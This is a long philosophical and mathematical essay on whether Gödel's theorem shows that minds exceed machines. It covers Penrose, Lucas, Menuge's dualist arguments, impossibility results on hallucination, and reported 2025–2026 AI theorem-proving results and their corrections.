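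None of these experiments found non-computable behaviour, and it is hard to see how any experiment could do so directly, because for any finite list of results, there is a program that could print it. Evidence for a non-computable choice in the brain would have to come indirectly, from a theory that implied it and had succeeded in other tests.

### Chalmers's objection to quantum accounts

In "Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness" (1995), Chalmers suggested that quantum theories of consciousness appeal to people because both subjects are mysterious, so they hope a single solution will explain both. But he argued that these theories have the same difficulty as computational ones. One can ask why a collapse in a microtubule should feel like anything, just as one can ask why a computation should. Ma and Wang ask more specifically which collapses would correspond to the redness of red.

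Making the process non-computable doesn't help with this. Aaronson remarked that a device for solving the halting problem seems just as "robotic" as a Turing machine.

Supporters of Orch OR answer that elementary experience is already part of the geometry of spacetime, and that a collapse gives the brain access to it. This may be true, but it treats experience as a basic ingredient of the world instead of explaining it. Someone who thinks the right computation produces experience could also treat the connection between the two as a basic law, which is close to Chalmers's own view.

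The objection is weaker against Penrose's claims about understanding. If understanding lets people do things that no computation can, non-computable physics could explain how they do them, even if it didn't explain the feeling of understanding. Penrose acknowledged in 1996 that finding the correct physical theory would not by itself resolve the mystery of the mind.

### Gödel's grounds for an immaterial mind

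Gödel reasoned that a mind that surpasses every machine must be more than the brain, because he believed the brain is a finite machine. Penrose denies that the brain is such a machine. Without knowing whether physics is computable, one cannot conclude that a non-computable mind is immaterial.

According to Hao Wang, Gödel expected science to refute the view that there is no mind separate from matter, perhaps by showing that the brain has too few nerve cells for what the mind observably does. Nobody has shown this. In a 1972 note, Gödel also objected that Turing had assumed the mind has a limited number of states, when the mind keeps developing and the number might grow without limit. That growth alone would not make the mind non-computable, because a Turing machine's tape also lets it pass through an unlimited number of different conditions. The mind would have to develop in a way that no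 algorithm could reproduce, and whether it does is still disputed.

### Two views of the soul

Substance dualists, most famously Descartes, hold that the mind or soul is a thing distinct from the body, although the two normally work together. Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas instead described the soul as the form of the body. On this view, a living body and its soul are no more two joined objects than a lump of wax and its shape are. The soul makes the matter a living human being. Aquinas also thought that the human soul does more than a shape does, because it can think without using a bodily organ.

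Menuge (2025), in *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI*, prefers a version of substance dualism taken from Augustine, in which the whole soul is present in every part of the body. He believes this explains why a person is one living thing and remains the same one as the body's matter changes. His arguments don't depend on this version, since they aim to show only that people have something immaterial in them. The arguments concern five powers that he thinks no purely physical system will have: insight into why something is true, awareness of where instructions lead, free will, knowledge of necessary truths, and creativity that goes beyond recombining what already exists.

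### Menuge's arguments

A language model can learn the rule that "if P then Q" and "P" together imply "Q". Menuge argues that it has no insight into the rule, because retraining it on bad arguments would make it stop following the rule. A student who had followed the proof would still accept the rule after months of hearing fallacies. But retraining changes the model's parameters, which is more like altering the student's brain than like arguing with her. A closer comparison would keep the parameters fixed, put the bad arguments in the input, and test whether the model still followed the rule.

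Menuge illustrates awareness of where instructions lead with a colleague's index, in which "Infinite loop" sends the reader to "Vicious circle", which sends the reader back. People notice this and stop, whereas a computer in a loop normally needs something outside the program to stop it. But a programmer can easily write a program that records each entry it looks up and stops when one repeats. In ID the Future's *Angus Menuge* (2026), a podcast conversation with Marks and Flynn, Menuge said that he would give up the argument if a machine recognised that it was in a loop and left it without anyone adding code. He would presumably deny that the program that checks for repeated entries recognises anything, because he thinks recognition requires self-consciousness.

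Menuge argues that machines cannot be conscious because a thought always belongs to a single subject, while a machine is a changing collection of separable parts. He adds that the weights in a model like ChatGPT constantly change, but GPT-3's weights change only during training. A brain is also a collection of parts, and its connections do keep changing. Menuge accepts that his argument applies to brains, which is why he thinks people need a soul. Those who disagree with him have to explain how organised parts could make up one subject, and he has to explain why they could not, which doesn't follow from the fact that no single part is the subject.

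Menuge bases his argument about necessary truths on the claim that numbers and rules of logic do not exist in space or time. He argues that a computer learns only from physical things, so it can find out what has always happened but not what must be true, whereas people can simply see that some things must be true. But if numbers cannot affect a computer because they are outside space and time, it is unclear how they could affect a soul. Menuge said in the podcast that we perceive them without interacting with them. He did not explain how, and someone who claimed that brains have the same ability would have explained no less.

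As evidence for free will, Menuge cites a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients who feel an urge to recheck a locked door learn to turn their attention to something else, such as gardening, and over time their brains change. Marks gives the example of refusing cigarettes until he no longer wanted them, and cites the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor's claim that nobody has found a brain signal for such refusals. But in 2007 Marcel Brass and Patrick Haggard reported that part of the frontal cortex was more active when people prepared a movement and then held back. The therapy is evidence that conscious effort changes the brain, but effort would also do this if it were itself a brain process.

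### How a soul could move a body

In 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked Descartes how a soul that takes up no space could make a body move. The success of physics has made her question harder to answer, because if physical causes account for everything neurons do, there is nothing left for the soul to cause.

Dualists can use Menuge's therapy cases to reply that we can know that the mind changes the brain without knowing how. They can add that people accepted gravity long before anyone could explain it, and that energy is conserved only in systems on which nothing outside acts. These are fair answers to the charge that mind and body cannot interact. Those who regard the soul as the form of the body can say that Elisabeth's question doesn't arise, since a form does not push the matter it organises. But if the soul is only the body's organisation, a functionalist might accept that view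 and look for a similar organisation in a machine. If the soul does something that the organised matter would not do by itself, they still have to answer Elisabeth's question.

In the ID the Future conversation, Menuge said that a person who acts for a reason can alter the probabilities that earlier causes had fixed. If so, some events in the brain would have to happen more or less often than physics predicts, which scientists could in principle test. They have not observed such a deviation, but they cannot yet measure a thinking brain accurately enough to rule one out.

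### Whether anyone could build such a mind

If Penrose is right, a device that used the same physics as the brain could be aware and understand, but it would not be a computer in Turing's sense. An ordinary quantum computer wouldn't be enough, because a Turing machine can simulate it, though perhaps very slowly. To build the device, engineers would need the missing theory and a way to protect a large superposition until it collapsed under its own gravity.

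If Marks and Menuge are right, no purely physical device could have a mind. That leaves open whether a built device could have a soul, which Turing considered in his 1950 paper when he replied to the objection that God gives souls only to people. He answered that God could give a soul to a machine if he saw fit, and that the machine's builders would not be taking over God's role any more than parents do when they have children.

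Menuge has a reason to resist this, since he follows Aristotle in distinguishing organisms from artefacts. An organism develops by a principle within it, as an embryo becomes a chicken, while an artefact is assembled from outside by people. A computer is an artefact by this standard, but an animal grown from cells that engineers had designed might not be.

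## Gödelian limits and the mathematics that language models now do

Lucas's and Penrose's arguments concern idealised machines that never assert anything false. Language models have begun to prove new theorems, but they also make mistakes, so Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to them in any simple way.

### Whether GPT-3 has a Gödel sentence

A Gödel sentence belongs to a formal system, so to find one for GPT-3 we would have to decide which sentences count as its theorems. If we counted everything it could write, the system would be inconsistent. When the software draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, every token has some chance of coming next, so GPT-3 could write both "0 = 1" and "0 is not equal to 1". An inconsistent system has no unprovable truths, so Gödel's theorem would not give us one for GPT-3.

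We might instead fix a prompt, have the software always pick the most probable token, and count only the sentences that GPT-3 then labels as true. The collection would change with the prompt, since GPT-3 wrote favorably about science as Sarah and unfavorably as Bob. It would probably also contain falsehoods, because GPT-3 often got sums wrong. And because GPT-3 accepts at most 2,048 tokens, it can label only finitely many sentences. A program could label all of these correctly just by storing the answers, so Gödel's theorem doesn't imply that a model with this limit must make mistakes.

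GPT-3 is a computable process, so it can't solve the halting problem. But Lucas and Penrose need a particular truth that the machine can't produce, and they can find one only if the machine is consistent. Lucas would have rejected GPT-3 as a model of the mind because it contradicts itself, which is a fair complaint about its reliability but doesn't require Gödel's theorem.

### Adding a proof checker

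A model that works with a proof checker is much closer to the machine Lucas had in mind. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. Suppose we list only the theorems whose proofs Lean has accepted. The model may propose bad arguments, but Lean rejects them, so everything on the list follows from Lean's axioms, which are somewhat stronger than Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory. If those axioms are consistent, they have a Gödel sentence, and no improvement to the model will put that sentence on the list.

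Lean checks that a conclusion follows, but not that it is the theorem someone wanted to prove. In *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, Le Duc and Liberti (2025) therefore kept a person in the process. One copy of GPT-5 proposes a proof, another looks for mistakes, and they repeat this until the second copy accepts the proof or time runs out. The model then rewrites the proof in Lean, and a person confirms that the premises and conclusion in Lean mean the same as the originals. Even then, only the Lean version is certain to be valid, because the proof in ordinary language may contain errors that the rewriting removed. A notice on the paper warns readers not to treat any of its proofs as correct yet, because the human part of the work was taking much longer than expected.

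### Moving to a stronger system

Mathematicians can change their axioms, and so can a model. Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, but mathematicians usually argue for its consistency like this:

1. The axioms of Peano arithmetic are true of the whole numbers.
2. Its rules lead only from truths to truths.
3. So all its theorems are true.
4. "0 = 1" is false, so it is not a theorem.
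5. An inconsistent system would prove "0 = 1", so Peano arithmetic is consistent.

Peano arithmetic can't express this argument because it can't define truth for its own sentences. Set theory and Lean's system can both express it. A model can therefore write the argument in Lean and prove the Gödel sentence of Peano arithmetic, as a mathematician would. The proof relies on stronger axioms, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that arithmetic is consistent, whether a model or a person gives it.

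The stronger system also has a Gödel sentence, so the model would have to move to a still stronger system to prove it. If the model always moves by a fixed rule, the whole series of systems has a Gödel sentence too, as Lucas pointed out. Otherwise someone or something has to choose the new axioms, and a consistency test is not enough to decide between them. As Batzoglou (2021) explains in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem*, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it remains consistent whether one adds its Gödel sentence or the negation of that sentence.

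A mathematician rejects the negation because it is false of the ordinary whole numbers. A model can give the same reason, which appears in many textbooks, but Lean can't certify the choice of axioms for either of them. The verified part of such a system is reliable, but it can prove only what follows from its axioms. The model can suggest new axioms, though with no guarantee that they are true. Mathematicians are in a similar position, since they can check their proofs but can't prove all their axioms. To show that mathematicians do better, Penrose would have to show that no program could match their judgement about axioms.

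### Proofs that hallucination is unavoidable

A language model is said to hallucinate when it makes plausible false statements. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, claimed to prove that no training can remove this entirely. They replaced the real world with a function that gives exactly one correct output for every input. A model learns from examples of inputs paired with their correct outputs. By their definition, it hallucinates if, however many examples it has seen, it still gets at least one input wrong.

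The proof resembles the one about the halting problem. It lists the models at every stage of their training and the questions, then defines the correct answers so that model 1 is wrong about question 1, model 2 about question 2, and so on. The table shows a small version with yes-or-no questions.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Model 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
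| Model 3 | No | No | No |
| Correct answer, by definition | No | No | Yes |

The list can be infinite, and it can include every model of the kinds proposed so far. The correct answers are still computable, because a program can run the nth model on the nth question and give a different answer. Xu and colleagues also proved that one can define the answers so that every model on the list is wrong about infinitely many questions.

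The proof is valid, but it defines the truth to contradict the models. It doesn't follow that a model must be wrong about capital cities or the doses of medicines. The reply "I don't know" also counts as a hallucination unless it is the correct output, although in ordinary use a model can avoid hallucinating by giving that reply. Infinitely many errors can still be rare. For example, infinitely many whole numbers are powers of ten, but only ten of them lie between one and a billion, inclusive. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), by Suzuki and colleagues, argues that with enough good training data the probability of such errors can become negligible.

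*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) describes a result by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala that is more informative about real models. They showed that a calibrated model, roughly one whose probabilities match how often things are true, must hallucinate at least about as often as the share of facts that appeared only once in its training. This limit is statistical and has nothing to do with whether minds are computable.

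A non-computable learner could in principle escape the theorem of Xu and colleagues. No program can produce a complete list of the computable functions that always give an answer, but such a learner could go through that list and choose the first function that fits its examples. After enough examples, it would have the right function. But people don't learn every computable function without error, and they make things up too, so the theorem doesn't show that people can do anything machines can't.

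### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, came closer to the arguments of Lucas and Penrose. They considered systems that may answer a question or reply "don't know", and gave three terms strict meanings:

- An accurate system never gives a wrong answer, though it may decline to answer.
- A system is trusted by a group of people if they all assume that it is accurate.
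- A human-level system has some chance of solving any problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

They proved that no system can have all three properties. In the simplest case, let A be an accurate system that always replies, and let G be a program that queries A about whether G will stop. G runs forever if A replies "yes" and stops at once if A gives any other reply.

1. If A replied "yes", G would run forever and A would be wrong.
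2. A is accurate, so it doesn't reply "yes".
3. So G stops.
4. Anyone who trusts A can follow this proof and conclude that G stops, but A can never give that answer.

The full proof also covers systems that use chance or sometimes never reply. In another version, a program queries A about whether the program will still be running after a certain number of steps. People who trust A have a short proof that it will be, but A has to output "don't know" unless it spends nearly that many steps on the question. So the limit doesn't depend on unlimited computing time.

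The reasoning is much like Penrose's proof that a sound procedure misses some computation, but Panigrahy and Sharan state the assumption of soundness and call it trust. They do not claim that people surpass every machine. Their theorem allows a system to be accurate and human-level if nobody trusts it. Such a system is close to an algorithm that is sound but that people cannot recognise as sound, a possibility Penrose thought far-fetched.

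The people in the proof have an advantage because G's behavior depends on A's answer, not theirs. A different program that took "A is accurate" as an axiom could also prove that G stops. The same construction works with a person in place of A. Suppose a program asks Alice whether it will stop, runs forever if she says yes, and otherwise stops. Anyone who trusts Alice never to be wrong can work out that the program will stop, but she can't say so without making it false. The theorem therefore shows a difference between the one who has to answer and an outside observer, and either could be a machine.

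Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that a system with this limit could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Current language models give wrong answers, so they aren't accurate in the sense the theorem requires, and the theorem doesn't limit what they can prove.

### What GPT-5 could prove in 2025

In *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) asked whether GPT-5 could prove simple conjectures that nobody had proved. The test doesn't involve incompleteness, despite its name. They chose five problems from their own field, which studies how to pick the best combination of things when some overlap in value, as a computer and a tablet do. For each problem, they gave GPT-5 one or two relevant papers but not the answer they expected. They thought a strong student could solve any of the problems within a day.

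GPT-5 produced nearly correct proofs for three of the five problems. For one of these, its result differed from the researchers' conjecture, and when they checked, they found that their conjecture was false. It failed on a fourth problem, which required combining ideas from two papers. On the last problem, it proposed the method the researchers had in mind but couldn't show that the method worked, and they found that the problem was harder than they had thought.

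Feldman and Karbasi's description of the first proof supports both sides of the pattern-matching dispute. GPT-5 adapted a published proof correctly apart from small inaccuracies, but it stayed close to the original even where another approach would have been more natural. The two failed proofs looked convincing until the researchers examined them in detail. Five problems are too few to estimate how often GPT-5 would succeed, and the researchers couldn't rule out that someone had already published the answers.

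In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that he marks a problem as open when he doesn't know of a solution.

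### Claims and corrections in 2026

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had solved one of the seven problems for which the Clay Institute offers a million dollars each. The proof shows that, under the equations for fluid flow, a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. OpenAI released a written proof and a Lean version. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two don't match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version is probably a correct solution, and OpenAI has suggested that its models may have found two different proofs.

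On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and chosen the results it considered significant. The number of manuscripts therefore doesn't measure how often the model succeeds. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error in one of them, and revised 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) adds that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found seven relevant, and one of those seven had a formal proof in Lean.

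About 42 per cent of the main results in OpenAI's collection have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the proofs to be correct or repairable, but thinks some without a Lean version will contain errors, possibly serious ones. So the collection is strong evidence that the model can prove new theorems, though nobody yet knows how many of its proofs are correct.

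On 26 October, OpenAI claimed another result, about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between particles. The official problem asks for a proof that the theory exists as exact mathematics and that it has a property called a mass gap, which is still unproved. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five external physicists confirmed on 10 November that the model had proved existence. They checked that the statement in Lean was the right one, but did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not released.

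On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid. The proof must also start from the right statement, and Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* noted shortly afterwards that nobody outside the team had yet reported checking that. James Maynard of Oxford was 98 or 99 per cent sure the proof was right.

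Alpöge chose the approach, but he said Claude then far outpaced him and supplied key steps he did not yet fully understand. If the proof is right, it also shows that Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis as an extra axiom is consistent, which was Koellner's example of a system whose consistency was hard to judge. People would then know this through a proof that one of its authors does not yet fully understand.

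### Penrose's "artificial cleverness"

Penrose has suggested that "artificial cleverness" would be a better name for what current AI has, which fits his view that intelligence requires understanding and understanding requires awareness. On this view, a machine without awareness could prove any number of theorems without being intelligent. But he has also argued that the lack of understanding shows in what computers do, and some of his favourite examples come from chess.

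In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose described a position in which the chess computer Deep Thought had far fewer pieces than its opponent but was safe behind a wall of pawns. It could have drawn by moving its king back and forth. Instead it captured a rook with one of the pawns, which opened the wall and lost the game. In 2017 the Penrose Institute published a similar puzzle, in which White has only a king and four pawns against a queen, two rooks, three bishops and some pawns. The queen and rooks are trapped, and all three bishops move on dark squares, so White can draw by keeping the king on light ones. Good players soon see this, but chess programs rated Black as far ahead.

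These positions are good evidence that the programs did not detect what people see. Panigrahy and Sharan, who cite the 2017 puzzle, attribute such errors to the narrow way chess programs work. The positions are not evidence of a non-computable ability in people, because chess has finitely many positions and a program with enough time could work out the correct result of each. In 2023 Tom Zahavy and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that a group of differently trained versions of AlphaZero solved twice as many difficult puzzles as a single version, including positions like Penrose's.

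### What a record of proofs can show

A program can print any finite list of theorems, so no record of machine success can refute the claim that human mathematical ability is non-computable, and the history of human mathematics can't establish it either.

Gödel's theorem does not imply that computers cannot find these proofs. A program that tried every possible proof in Lean would eventually prove any theorem that has one. But an alphabet of 50 symbols allows about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of length 100, so something has to guide the search, and in people we call it insight. Whatever guides the models now works well enough to reach results that people had sought for decades. In the polemical essay *On AI and Progress in Mathematics*, Runge (2026) asserts that AI systems have become better than even the best mathematicians at proving and validating results, though he expects that some original research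 will remain beyond them.

If finding deep proofs required a non-computable ability, we would expect computers to find easy proofs but keep failing at deep ones. Their success with deep proofs is therefore evidence against the idea that mathematical insight visibly needs something more than computation. The evidence is weaker if the models took their best ideas from people. OpenAI's proof builds on the techniques of Tadeusz Balaban, and the physicist Edward Witten said that no obvious obstacle had prevented Balaban from finishing the work on Yang–Mills theory that he began in the 1980s. But human mathematicians also build on earlier work, and by Alpöge's account some of the key steps in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from Claude.

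A defender of Penrose can also point out that every theorem Lean accepts follows from one set of axioms, whereas Penrose's argument is about our ability to go beyond any such set. This is correct, but nearly all published theorems also follow from the standard axioms of set theory. So if the non-computable ability appears only when people go beyond their axioms, it makes no visible difference to most of mathematics.

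### A machine whose soundness nobody could prove

Gödel allowed in 1951 that a finite rule might produce everything the human mind can prove. In a remark that Hao Wang published in 1974, he added that people might even discover such a theorem-proving machine by experience, but could not prove that it matched human mathematical intuition, or even that all its theorems about whole numbers were correct.

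Developers learn about language models' abilities in much the same way, by training the models and testing the results. Current models do not fit Gödel's description, because some of their proofs are wrong. A model whose theorems are all checked in Lean doesn't fit it either, because anyone who knows that Lean's axioms are sound also knows that the Gödel sentence for those axioms is true, and the model can't prove that sentence in Lean.

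A machine of the kind Gödel described would have to be right without relying on axioms that people could recognise as sound. People might trust it because they had never found a mistake in its work. By Panigrahy and Sharan's argument, they could then name a program that stops, although the machine could never report that it does. But they would be relying on its record, and no finite record could prove that the machine would never make a mistake.
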